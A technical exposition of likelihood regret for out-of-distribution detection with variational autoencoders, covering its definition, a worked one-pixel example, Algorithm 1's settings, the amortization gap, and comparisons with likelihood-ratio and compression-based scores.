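Likelihood regret keeps the trained model and its unreliable likelihood, and re-fits only the inference step to the test image. Xiao and colleagues reason that re-fitting gains a well-trained VAE little on an image like its training data, because the encoder already handles such images well. On an image unlike that data, the encoder's output is much less likely to be near the best choice, so re-fitting can gain more.

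### The definition

Training produces a decoder $\theta^*$ and an encoder $\phi^*$ that together give approximately the highest average ELBO over the $N$ training images. The encoder affects an image's ELBO only through its output, the mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$ of each code dimension. Xiao and colleagues write $\tau(x,\phi)$ for these numbers and treat the ELBO as a function of them, $\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\tau)$. With a 100-dimensional code, $\tau$ contains 200 numbers.

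For a test image $x$, the decoder stays at $\theta^*$ and the search runs over all values of $\tau$:

$$\hat\tau(x) = \arg\max_{\tau}\,\mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\tau).$$

Likelihood regret (LR) is the gain over the trained encoder:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\hat\tau(x)) - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\phi^*).$$

The likelihood regret of an input $x$, in nats, is the ELBO under the best latent distribution for $x$ minus the ELBO that the VAE normally gives.

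Exact regret cannot be negative. The search over $\tau$ includes the trained encoder's output, so the maximum ELBO is at least as high as the encoder's. Regret is zero when no other $\tau$ gives a higher ELBO than the encoder's output.

Regret is the difference between two lower bounds on the same log-likelihood. A NeurIPS reviewer of Xiao and colleagues noted, in a comment on notation, that $p_\theta(x)$ does not depend on the encoder. Re-fitting $\tau$ therefore leaves the model's likelihood for the image unchanged. Xiao and colleagues are speaking loosely when they also describe regret as the logarithm of a ratio between two likelihoods, as are Salehi and colleagues when they describe it as a comparison with a model that maximises the likelihood of a single image.

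### A worked example

A VAE with a one-dimensional code $z$ and a one-pixel input $x$ can be solved by hand. Suppose the prior on $z$ is a standard Gaussian and the decoder outputs a Gaussian with mean $z$ and variance 1. The best code distribution for $x$ is then a Gaussian with mean $x/2$ and variance 0.5. Suppose also that the encoder has learned this rule for inputs between −3 and 3, but returns a mean of 1.5 for inputs above 3.

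For $x = 2$ the encoder gives a mean of 1, which is the best value, so the regret is 0. For $x = 8$ it gives 1.5 when the best mean is 4:

| Code distribution for $x = 8$ | Reconstruction term | KL penalty | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder, mean 1.5 | −22.29 | 1.22 | −23.52 |
| Re-fitted, mean 4 | −9.17 | 8.10 | −17.27 |

The regret is 6.25 nats, because moving the code away from the prior improves the reconstruction term by 13.13 nats and increases the penalty by 6.88 nats.

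### Where the name comes from

Xiao and colleagues took the name from online learning, the study of algorithms that make a sequence of decisions and incur a loss after each one. There, regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of some comparator. In *Online Learning* (2019), Orabona traces the term to work by Savage and Milnor in 1951 and Hannan in 1957.

The comparator can be fixed or changing. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), a study of language models in repeated decisions and games, sets out both versions. Write $f_t$ for the loss function in round $t$ and $\pi_t$ for the algorithm's decision. Standard regret uses the best single decision for all rounds, and dynamic regret uses the best decision for each round separately:

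$$\text{standard} = \sum_t f_t(\pi_t) - \min_{\pi}\sum_t f_t(\pi), \qquad \text{dynamic} = \sum_t f_t(\pi_t) - \sum_t \min_{\pi} f_t(\pi).$$

Standard regret can be negative. Suppose option A has a loss of 0 in the first round and 1 in the second, while option B has a loss of 1 and then 0. An algorithm that picks A and then B has a total loss of 0, whereas sticking with either option gives a total loss of 1, so the algorithm's standard regret is −1. Dynamic regret cannot be negative, because it compares each decision with the best one for that round.

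Likelihood regret corresponds to dynamic regret. If the loss is the negative ELBO and the decision is the code distribution, each test image's likelihood regret is one term of the dynamic regret sum. Unlike an online learner, the VAE learns nothing between one test image and the next. Online learning uses regret to measure how good the algorithm is, with a good algorithm's regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, whereas OOD detection uses it to judge the input.

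### Algorithm 1

No formula gives $\hat\tau(x)$ for a neural decoder, so Xiao and colleagues search for it by gradient descent. Their Algorithm 1 takes a test image, the trained VAE, a number of samples $K$, a number of steps $S$ and a learning rate $\gamma$.

1. Estimate the image's log-likelihood under the trained VAE with the importance-weighted bound, $L_{\mathrm{VAE}} = \mathcal{L}_K(x;\theta^*,\phi^*)$.
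2. Copy the trained encoder, $\phi = \phi^*$. This happens afresh for every image, so earlier test images cannot affect later scores.
3. Repeat the next line $S$ times.
4. Change $\phi$ slightly so as to raise the ELBO of this one image, $\mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\phi)$, using the Adam optimiser. Adam is a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter.
5. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the adjusted encoder, $L_{\mathrm{OPT}} = \mathcal{L}_K(x;\theta^*,\phi)$.
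6. Return $\mathrm{LR} = L_{\mathrm{OPT}} - L_{\mathrm{VAE}}$.

The fourth line requires the gradient of an average over random codes. To compute it, VAEs use a method that Burda and colleagues describe, which draws noise $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and sets $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$. The randomness then comes from $\epsilon$, so the gradient can pass through $z$ to the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

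As written, the algorithm adjusts the encoder's weights, and Xiao and colleagues call the resulting score $\mathrm{LR}_E$. Their other version, $\mathrm{LR}_Z$, adjusts the mean and variance directly and is closer to the definition. Both start from the trained encoder's output and use a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. $\mathrm{LR}_E$ takes 100 steps and $\mathrm{LR}_Z$ takes 300.

The paper never gives a value for $K$. The instructions published with Xiao and colleagues' code don't give one either, though they do name the script that computes the score, compute_LR.py.

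### How the computed score differs from the definition

Likelihood regret is defined as the difference between two ELBOs, but the algorithm computes the difference between two importance-weighted bounds, $L_{\mathrm{OPT}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{VAE}}$. These differences agree on average only when $K = 1$. As $K$ grows, both bounds rise towards the true log-likelihood, which is the same for both encoders, so the computed regret shrinks towards zero.

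In the worked example with $x = 8$, the re-fitted distribution is exactly right, so its bound is the true log-likelihood for every $K$. The trained encoder's bound improves as $K$ grows, so the computed regret falls from 6.25 nats with one sample to about 4.8 with two, and keeps falling with more. Because $K$ changes what the score measures, its absence from the paper matters more than the absence of a setting that affected only precision. Averaging the logarithms of the $K$ weights, instead of taking the logarithm of their average, would estimate the ELBO in the definition with the same samples.

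The computed score can also be negative. Both estimates depend on random codes, so sampling noise alone can make $L_{\mathrm{OPT}}$ the smaller one when the true gain is tiny. The optimiser also raises the ELBO rather than the importance-weighted bound $\mathcal{L}_K$. Moving from a broad code distribution that covers several good codes to a narrow one around a single good code can raise the ELBO but lower $\mathcal{L}_K$.

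Finally, the search may stop long before it reaches $\hat\tau(x)$. Xiao and colleagues write that they optimise "until convergence", but their settings fix the number of steps. Adam typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so at a rate of $10^{-4}$, 300 steps can shift each mean in $\mathrm{LR}_Z$ by only about 0.03, which is small next to the prior's standard deviation of 1. In the worked example, the search would move the mean from 1.5 to 1.53 and recover about 0.15 of the 6.25 nats.

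If the results were produced with the reported settings, $\mathrm{LR}_Z$ mostly reflects how steeply the ELBO rises at the encoder's output, and only indirectly how far away the optimum is. The score can still rank images usefully, since a steep slope indicates a poor fit. Xiao and colleagues do not report how the results change with $K$ or the number of steps.

The step limit may also help explain why $\mathrm{LR}_E$ usually detects out-of-distribution images slightly better than $\mathrm{LR}_Z$. Xiao and colleagues suggest that adjusting the encoder is more constrained, which stops the codes of in-distribution images from moving too far. This explanation is doubtful because, for a single image, the weights of the encoder's last layer can produce any mean and variance, so both versions have the same optimum in principle.

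Within the step limit, $\mathrm{LR}_E$ can probably shift the code means further. In the CIFAR-10 encoder, each code mean depends on 4,096 weights in the last layer alone. Each weight can move by about 0.01 in 100 steps, and these small changes can add up to a shift much larger than 0.03. The advantage of $\mathrm{LR}_E$ may therefore come from getting closer to the optimum, but no experiment in the paper separates the two explanations.

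### Running time

Xiao and colleagues report that computing likelihood regret takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on average, about the same as one importance-weighted likelihood estimate. They do not name the hardware or say which version they timed. The figure seems inconsistent with Algorithm 1, which needs two such estimates in addition to the optimisation. It probably covers only the optimisation steps, in which case a full score takes around 0.9 seconds. Scoring 5,000 ID and 5,000 OOD images one at a time would then take about two and a half hours.

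$\mathrm{LR}_Z$ is easier to run in parallel, because each image in a batch has its own mean and variance but shares one decoder with the others. $\mathrm{LR}_E$ needs a separate copy of the encoder's weights for every image. A reviewer called the overhead "very little" and put it "on the scale of seconds", which is acceptable for checking occasional inputs but slow for a system that handles many images a second.

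### Why the decoder stays fixed

Xiao and colleagues first define regret generally as the gain in likelihood from replacing the trained model configuration with the best one for a single input. Taken literally, this would require re-fitting the whole VAE to each input. They avoid this because a generative model can easily overfit a single image and give it a very high likelihood, whether or not the image is out-of-distribution.

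Re-fitting avoids overfitting even though the CIFAR-10 encoder has about 1.5 million weights and the decoder about 1.9 million, both far more than the 3,072 values in an image. The encoder's weights can affect the ELBO only through the 200 numbers in $\tau$, and the fixed decoder still has to produce the image from that code using the mapping it learned in training. Moving the code far from the prior also raises the KL penalty. However long the optimisation runs, the re-fitted ELBO cannot exceed the fixed decoder's log-likelihood, $\log p_{\theta^*}(x)$.

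Re-fitting the decoder changes the likelihood itself and removes this upper limit. Xiao and colleagues tested re-fitting the decoder alone and re-fitting it together with the encoder. The table lists the AUROCs for both versions and for the VAE's plain likelihood.

| ID/OOD pair | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Plain likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST/MNIST | 0.189 | 0.124 | 0.201 |
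| Fashion-MNIST/KMNIST | 0.609 | 0.495 | 0.731 |
| Fashion-MNIST/notMNIST | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.943 |
| Fashion-MNIST/Noise | 0.004 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST/Constant | 1 | 0.989 | 0.928 |
| CIFAR-10/SVHN | 0.212 | 0.195 | 0.193 |
| CIFAR-10/LSUN | 0.526 | 0.468 | 0.494 |
| CIFAR-10/CelebA | 0.655 | 0.488 | 0.465 |
| CIFAR-10/Noise | 0 | 0.002 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10/Constant | 0.435 | 0.322 | 0.258 |

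Re-fitting only the encoder scores 0.988 on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST and 0.875 on CIFAR-10/SVHN, the two best-known test cases. Re-fitting the decoder as well makes the method perform much worse on both.

Apart from the noise rows, the AUROCs are close to those of plain likelihood because the decoder overfits. With a categorical decoder, the log-likelihood of an image can never exceed 0. If the decoder memorises the test image, the re-fitted ELBO rises to nearly 0 whatever the image is. Regret is then approximately $0 - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\phi^*)$, the negative of the original ELBO. The score therefore ranks images by low likelihood again and has the same failure it was meant to correct.

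Noise is an exception to the pattern because it is hard to memorise. A decoder cannot get below 8 BPD on random intensities without memorising individual pixels. The Fashion-MNIST VAE starts at 8.89 BPD on noise, so without such memorisation it can gain at most 0.89 BPD, or about 630 nats per image. It starts at 3.20 BPD on clothes and could gain up to about 2,270 nats by memorising them. Clothes would then have much higher regret than noise, which matches the AUROCs near 0 in the noise rows. The paper does not give the number of steps in these runs, so it is unclear how close the decoders came to full memorisation.

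## Why regret can succeed where likelihood fails

A short calculation shows why regret can avoid the failures of likelihood, and also which inputs regret must miss. Xiao and colleagues offer the intuition that the encoder works better on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. This does not explain regret's advantage, because regret and likelihood both come from the same ELBO.

### The likelihood cancels

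Recall that the ELBO falls short of the log-likelihood by the divergence between the code distribution $q$ and the true posterior:

$$\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,q) = \log p_\theta(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(z)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)\right].$$

Let $q_\phi$ be the trained encoder's Gaussian for an image and $q^*$ the re-fitted one. Both ELBOs use the same decoder and therefore contain the same $\log p_\theta(x)$. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

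$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q^*(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)\right].$$

Regret measures how much closer re-fitting brings the code distribution to the true posterior, and it has no term for the likelihood of the image. So although low entropy raises the average likelihood of an out-of-distribution dataset, it cannot by itself make that dataset's images score as in-distribution.

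The same holds for some biases of the decoder. For example, the Bernoulli decoder's built-in penalty for mid-grey pixels is the same for every code, so it affects both ELBOs equally and leaves regret unchanged. A score that compares two separately trained models lacks this property, because each model assigns the image its own likelihood.

*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a related score for VAEs with several layers of codes. The score is the ELBO minus a second bound, which draws the codes of the lowest layers from the model's prior instead of the encoder. The two log-likelihood terms cancel here too, leaving only divergences between code distributions.

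### The amortization gap

The quantity left over already had a name. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, call the whole shortfall of the ELBO the inference gap and split it in two:

$$\log p_\theta(x) - \mathcal{L}[q_\phi] = \underbrace{\log p_\theta(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q_\phi]}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

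The approximation gap exists because a Gaussian with independent dimensions seldom matches the true posterior exactly. The amortization gap comes from using one encoder for all images instead of fitting the code distribution to each. An image's likelihood regret is its amortization gap. Havtorn and colleagues credit the re-fitting step to Cremer and colleagues and to Mattei and Frellsen. Xiao and colleagues added the idea of using the gap as evidence about the input.

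Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps on training images, in nats per image:

| Training set | Log-likelihood | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −89.80 | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −97.47 | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | −816.9 | 14.75 | 37.47 |

They reduced every pixel value to 0 or 1, so these likelihoods are not comparable with those of the 256-level models of Xiao and colleagues. Still, an amortization gap of tens of nats is small beside the 1,040 nats by which the CIFAR-10 VAE of Xiao and colleagues favours SVHN. A difference of that size in $\log p_\theta(x)$ easily outweighs the encoder's error in the ELBO.

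The gap also grows with the difficulty of the dataset. In-distribution photographs therefore probably have higher regret than in-distribution digits, and an out-of-distribution image has to exceed that baseline before regret can distinguish it. Although regret does not contain the likelihood, it still depends somewhat on image complexity.

Cremer and colleagues searched much longer for $q^*$ than Xiao and colleagues did. They started from the prior, used a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, and stopped only when the ELBO, averaged over 100 steps, had failed to improve ten times in a row. Xiao and colleagues' scores therefore probably understate the true gaps.

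In another experiment, Cremer and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST, discarded its encoder and trained new ones for the same frozen decoder. The log-likelihood stayed at −84.70 nats because it does not depend on the encoder. A new encoder without hidden layers had an amortization gap of 43.22 nats. Adding an invertible transformation of its output, which also added parameters, cut the gap to 12.86 nats. Two VAEs can therefore assign the same likelihood to every image and still produce very different regrets.

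*From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026), a study of VAE training for a class of statistical models, splits the encoder's shortfall into the part that no setting of its weights could remove and the part that remains because training did not find the best weights. Regret is the sum of the two, so a high score can come from an encoder that is too simple or from one that needed more training. Neither cause helps identify out-of-distribution images unless it affects them more than in-distribution ones.

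Regret leaves out the approximation gap, which may also carry some evidence that an image is out of distribution. Cremer and colleagues found that a decoder adapts to the code distribution used in training. The best Gaussian fell 1.4 nats short of the log-likelihood in an MNIST model trained with Gaussian codes, and 24.6 nats short in one trained with a more flexible distribution. Nothing in training pushes the posteriors of out-of-distribution images toward a Gaussian shape, so their approximation gaps could well be larger, and regret would not include the difference.

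### A foreign input where the density is highest

In the one-pixel VAE of the previous section, the likelihood for $x$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and the true posterior is a Gaussian with mean $x/2$ and variance 0.5. Suppose all training inputs lie near 4 or −4, and the foreign input is 0. The fixed decoder cannot adapt to the two clusters, so the density peaks at 0, where there is no training data.

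Likelihood gets this case wrong. The log-likelihood is

$$\log p_\theta(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 4\pi - \tfrac{x^2}{4},$$

which is −5.27 at 4 and −1.27 at 0. The foreign input comes out ahead by 4 nats.

Suppose next that the encoder has learned the right means at the clusters, 2 for inputs near 4 and −2 for inputs near −4. Training does not constrain its output between the clusters. If it outputs a mean of 1.5 for an input of 0, with the correct variance, its divergence from the true posterior is $1.5^2/(2 \times 0.5) = 2.25$ nats.

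| Input | Log-likelihood | ELBO, encoder wrong at 0 | Regret | ELBO, encoder right at 0 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (familiar) | −5.27 | −5.27 | 0 | −5.27 | 0 |
| 0 (foreign) | −1.27 | −3.52 | 2.25 | −1.27 | 0 |

The ELBO already includes the encoder's error at 0, but it still ranks the foreign input 1.75 nats higher because a 4-nat likelihood advantage outweighs the 2.25-nat error. Regret removes that advantage and leaves only the error, so it ranks the two inputs correctly.

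The last two columns show the failure. A linear encoder fitted to the two clusters would learn the rule $x/2$, which is also exactly right at 0. Regret is then 0 for both inputs, so the detector misses the foreign one. The decoder, the prior and all the likelihoods are the same in both cases. Only the encoder's behaviour between the clusters differs, and the training data do not determine it.

### Why the bound has to stay loose

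Algorithm 1's score shrinks towards zero as the number of samples $K$ grows. In the example, the regret of the foreign input falls from 2.25 nats with one sample to about 0.01 with 5,000, the number that Cremer and colleagues used for their likelihood estimates.

The estimate converges much more slowly in a real VAE, where the code has 100 dimensions and the weights of different samples vary far more. A moderate $K$ therefore weakens the score without erasing it. Taking more samples, the usual advice for a better estimate, is wrong here because it corrects the encoder's mistakes, which the score uses as its signal.

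Havtorn and colleagues avoid the problem by tightening only one of their two bounds. As the number of samples grows, that bound approaches $\log p_\theta(x)$, and their score approaches the divergence between the looser bound's code distribution and the true posterior, which does not vanish. They expect the score to improve with more samples.

The same change would work for regret. A many-sample estimate of $\log p_\theta(x)$ minus the trained encoder's plain ELBO approaches the whole inference gap, including the approximation gap, as the number of samples grows, and it needs no re-fitting. This score would differ from the one Xiao and colleagues tested, and its accuracy would depend on the encoder producing at least some good latent codes for out-of-distribution images.

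### Regret on familiar images

A usable detector needs low regret on new images from the training distribution, which low regret on the training images does not guarantee. Cremer and colleagues tracked the gaps on training and validation images of Fashion-MNIST. The approximation gap was about the same on both, but in every model they tried, the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. A larger encoder shrank the amortization gap on the training set from 4.22 to 3.09 nats, but it did markedly worse on validation images than a more flexible code distribution.

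Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, isolated the effect more directly. (This is not the Zhang who attributes the likelihood reversal to poor model fit.) They trained a VAE on binary MNIST for 1,000 epochs, and its test performance got worse. When they froze the decoder at each stage and re-trained the encoder on the test images, test performance stayed nearly stable, so most of the apparent overfitting came from the encoder. The gap between the two curves grows with longer training. It is the average likelihood regret of in-distribution test images, except that one encoder is shared across the whole test set.

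*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) concludes that an overly expressive encoder hurts generalization, so limiting its capacity can help. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) likewise describes encoders as more prone to overfitting than decoders.

When Xiao and colleagues quadrupled the number of channels in their CIFAR-10 VAE, the model overfitted, and the AUROC of $\mathrm{LR}_E$ against SVHN fell from 0.875 to 0.79. They attribute the drop to larger regret on CIFAR-10 test images. But the same model's AUROC against CelebA faces rose from 0.714 to 0.753.

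As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues also propose training the encoder on a mixture of real images and samples drawn from the model. The samples provide an unlimited supply of extra images similar to the training set. In principle, this should lower regret on familiar images and leave it largely unchanged on foreign ones, because a CIFAR-10 model does not generate house numbers. However, they aimed to improve compression and did not use the method for detection.

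### Regret on foreign images

The encoder must also do badly on foreign images, which is the weakest step in the argument because nothing in training ensures it. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Xiao and colleagues asked whether, after training on red squares, red circles and blue squares, the score would treat a blue circle as familiar and a car as foreign. An encoder that has learned colour and shape separately will probably encode the blue circle correctly and so give it low regret. That is the right result if the user counts new combinations of familiar features as familiar, and a miss if the user counts them as foreign.

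Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured such cases in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* They trained VAEs on computer-generated scenes of animals against backgrounds, leaving certain combinations out of the training set. A simple classifier then predicted the contents of each scene from the encoder's output, and a scene counted as correct only if every predicted label was right.

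| Combinations kept out of training | Accuracy on familiar scenes | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Animal with background | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| Animal with texture | 100% | 56.3% |
| Animal with animal | 99.9% | 99.9% |

All three encoders were nearly perfect on familiar scenes, but on unseen combinations their results ranged from almost complete failure to no loss of accuracy. Accuracy didn't drop when the animals never overlapped, so each part of the picture depended on only one animal. If regret follows accuracy, it would be high for a penguin in an unfamiliar desert and close to normal for an unfamiliar pair of animals.

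Brady and colleagues also offer a reason why encoders fail more often than decoders. Under their assumptions about how the parts of a scene combine, the constraint that lets a decoder handle new combinations has the same form everywhere. The matching constraint for an encoder depends on the geometry of the set of possible images, which is unknown outside the training data. Regret is large when the encoder fails but the decoder does not.

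Their repair of the encoder supports this reading. Starting from the encoder's output, they searched for a better code by gradient descent on the reconstruction error. This raised accuracy on unseen combinations of animals with backgrounds and with textures, so better codes existed that the encoder had missed. The search is nearly the re-fitting step of likelihood regret, without the KL penalty. However, these scenes are much closer to the training data than SVHN is to CIFAR-10, and correct classification does not guarantee a high ELBO.

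*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) found contrary evidence in models whose training data lacked some combinations of factors such as object colour. The encoders placed the unseen combinations in code space by extending the grid formed by the familiar ones. The decoders could also generate the corresponding images, so regret would probably miss such inputs.

Stronger encoders may widen this blind spot. Brady and colleagues found that encoders built on networks pretrained on large image collections handled unseen combinations better than encoders trained from scratch. A VAE with such an encoder might produce better codes in general and have lower regret on out-of-distribution images.

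The features that models learn from Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, the two best-known test datasets, suggest why regret does work on them. Havtorn and colleagues trained one hierarchical VAE on each dataset, gave both models the same images, and compared their internal representations. The early layers, which respond to edges and similar details, correlated strongly between the two models, while the later layers correlated much less. An encoder can therefore encode the strokes of an unfamiliar digit correctly in its early layers and still produce a poor final code.

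Xiao and colleagues compared their VAEs' reconstructions before and after re-fitting and saw no obvious difference, except some improvement on MNIST digits. Regret separates datasets whose reconstructions look fine even before re-fitting, so much of the gain from re-fitting must come from small changes across many pixels or from the KL penalty.

### What the decoder contributes

A bad code raises regret only if the fixed decoder can do better with another one. In the extreme case, the decoder ignores its code, and the true posterior equals the prior for every image. The encoder then learns to output the prior, which is already optimal, so regret is zero for both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

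A result on sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activations into a small number of active features, illustrates the point. These networks also have a single encoder for all inputs, and their decoder is a list of feature directions called a dictionary. In synthetic tests, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026, *Stop Probing, Start Coding*) held out some combinations of features and compared the encoder with a search run separately for each input. The search recovered the held-out combinations almost perfectly when given the true dictionary. With the learned dictionary, it was hardly better than the encoder, because many of the learned directions were wrong.

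By analogy, the encoder and decoder can both fail on an unfamiliar image, and re-fitting then gains little. The analogy is loose, since Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured recovery of the true features, and a search can raise a VAE's ELBO without finding the true code. Their result also concerns only one kind of distribution shift. But it does show that the amortization gap can widen on unfamiliar inputs without accounting for most of the failure.

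The regret from an encoding error also depends on the decoder. If the encoder's distribution and the true posterior are Gaussians with the same variance $s^2$, an error of $\delta$ in the encoder's mean adds $\delta^2/(2s^2)$ nats. In the one-pixel example $s^2$ is 0.5, so an error of 1.5 adds 2.25 nats. If the decoder's output had variance 0.01 instead of 1, the true posterior would have a variance of about 0.0099 and the same error would add about 114 nats. A familiar image that the decoder renders precisely can therefore have more regret than a foreign image with a much worse code. This is a second way that properties of the image other than foreignness can affect the score.

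Finally, the search has to find the better code. Starting from the encoder's output seems reasonable even on unfamiliar data. *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026) trained a network to take an image of a fractal and recover the rules that generate it. On an outside benchmark that broke several assumptions of the training data, refining the network's guess matched the mean accuracy of a leading per-image optimiser and failed less often. But that refinement was a full optimisation, whereas Xiao and colleagues used short searches.

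### What the cancellation throws away

Discarding the likelihood helps when it ranks foreign inputs above training inputs, but hurts when it ranks them correctly. Suppose the one-pixel VAE trains on inputs near 0 and meets a foreign input of 8. The log-likelihood of 8 is 16 nats lower than that of 0, so 8 is easy to detect by likelihood. An encoder that has learned the rule $x/2$ gives 8 the correct code, with a mean of 4, so the regret is 0. The code's mean lies four standard deviations from the prior's mean, which also suggests that the input is foreign, but regret does not reflect this distance.

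Regret can also do worse than likelihood on real images. With the SVHN-trained VAE of Xiao and colleagues, likelihood detects CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.924 for $\mathrm{LR}_E$ and 0.842 for $\mathrm{LR}_Z$. The loss is moderate because the encoder's errors on CIFAR-10 still contain much of the information needed to distinguish it from SVHN. Li and colleagues object that scores designed to replace likelihood have no explicit guarantee of performing at least as well, and the identity explains why regret cannot have one.

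Huang, He and Lui (2024) point out in *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood* that an out-of-distribution image can be reconstructed well but have an unusual code, or the reverse, and that the two signals can offset each other in $\log p_\theta(x)$. With the same small VAEs as Xiao and colleagues, they found that the length of the code vector and the reconstruction error each separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN more clearly than the ELBO did. They therefore feed the outputs of the encoder and decoder to a second statistical model instead of reducing them to one likelihood.

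Because of the cancellation, likelihood regret is the part of the ELBO that $p_\theta(x)$ does not determine, so Huang and colleagues are wrong to count it among the generic tests that rely on $p_\theta(x)$ alone. Their broader criticism still applies, because regret reduces the encoder's error to a single number and ignores where in code space the encoder placed the image. They prove a detection guarantee for their own method that depends, among other things, on how far apart the familiar and foreign images are, how badly the encoder confuses them, and how quickly the decoder's output can change with the code. Likelihood regret has no comparable guarantee, and proving one would require an assumption about how the encoder behaves on images it has never seen.

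## Other scores that correct the likelihood

Likelihood regret belongs to a family of scores that compare an image's likelihood with a reference. In likelihood regret, the reference is the likelihood from the same VAE with a better latent code for that image. Other scores use a second trained model, a file compressor, the average likelihood of the training set, or the best likelihood the image could have received. The reference determines which errors in the likelihood cancel and which out-of-distribution images the score misses.

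The simplest members of the family are ratios between two models:

$$s(x) = \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) - \log p_\theta(x).$$

The entropy identity that helps explain the likelihood reversal also shows what such a ratio measures. For a dataset with distribution $p_D$, the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_D}[s(x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p_D\,\|\,p_\theta\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p_D\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\right].$$

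The dataset's entropy contributes equally to both log-likelihoods, so it cancels in their difference. The score is high for data that the reference model fits well compared with the main model. It fails when the reference model doesn't fit the out-of-distribution data comparatively well.

### A background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed the score in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* while working on DNA sequences. They trained a recurrent neural network on 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on classes that biologists discovered later. The model's likelihood separated the old classes from the new ones with an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which varies widely among bacteria but is a poor guide to whether a class is new. Images had a similar problem. Under a PixelCNN++,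 an improved PixelCNN, trained on Fashion-MNIST, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its proportion of black pixels.

Ren and colleagues assume that every input consists of a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, generated independently, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. They then train a second model, $p_{\theta_0}$, with the same architecture on corrupted copies of the training data. The corruption picks each position with probability $\mu$ and replaces its value with a random different one. This destroys most of the semantic structure and leaves the general statistics. The score is

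$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x),$$

and low values suggest that the input is foreign. If both models fit the background equally well, the background terms cancel and only the semantic part remains.

Suppose a picture of a shirt has 400 background pixels and 384 shirt pixels, and a picture of a digit has 650 background pixels and 134 stroke pixels. Both models assign a log-likelihood of −0.05 nats to each background pixel and −4 to each stroke pixel. The main model assigns −3 to each shirt pixel, and the background model assigns −4. The main model's log-likelihood is then −1,172 for the shirt and about −569 for the digit, so it wrongly ranks the digit above the shirt. The log-likelihood ratio is 384 for the shirt and 0 for the digit. Ratios on real images are also close to 0 for digits and mostly positive for clothes, and using them raises the AUROC on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST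 from 0.089 to 0.994.

The weak point is the corruption, because tuning it requires the designer to guess what foreign inputs will look like, whether the tuning data are real or simulated. Ren and colleagues tune $\mu$ and the strength of a penalty on large weights with a different foreign dataset from the one in the final test. They use notMNIST for the Fashion-MNIST model and greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10 model. They also show that simulated foreign data can be used to tune $\mu$.

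In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021; not the Choi of the 2018 Glow experiments) measured how much this guess matters. They computed the ratio with VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, using several kinds of corruption, and changed the brightness of the out-of-distribution CelebA faces.

| Corruption for the background model | AUROC, brightness ×0.2 | ×1 | ×1.8 |
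|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel values | 0.010 | 0.333 | 0.870 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.941 | 0.458 | 0.004 |

With a background model based on random pixel values, dark faces score as more in-distribution than CIFAR-10 photographs, and bright faces score as less so. With a background model based on blurring, the pattern reverses. Changing only the brightness moves the AUROC across almost its whole range, so neither background model isolates the semantic part of a face.

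### A file compressor

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, avoid the second model. A lossless compressor such as PNG turns an image into a file from which a program can recover it exactly. A file of $b$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-b}$, so the compressor acts as a general model of all images. Let $L(x)$ be the file length in bits divided by the number of pixel values. The score is

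$$S(x) = \mathrm{BPD}(x) - L(x),$$

and high values suggest that the image is foreign. A positive value means that the general compressor describes the image in fewer bits than the specialised model does.

They justify this correction by arguing that complexity accounts for most of the variation in likelihood. They took noise images, averaged the pixels in larger and larger blocks, and scaled the results back to full size. The likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily as the blocks grew. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between file length and log-likelihood was −0.90 or stronger for models trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10/SVHN, file length alone had an AUROC of 0.077 and Glow's likelihood had 0.083, so the likelihood provides little information beyond file length on this pair.

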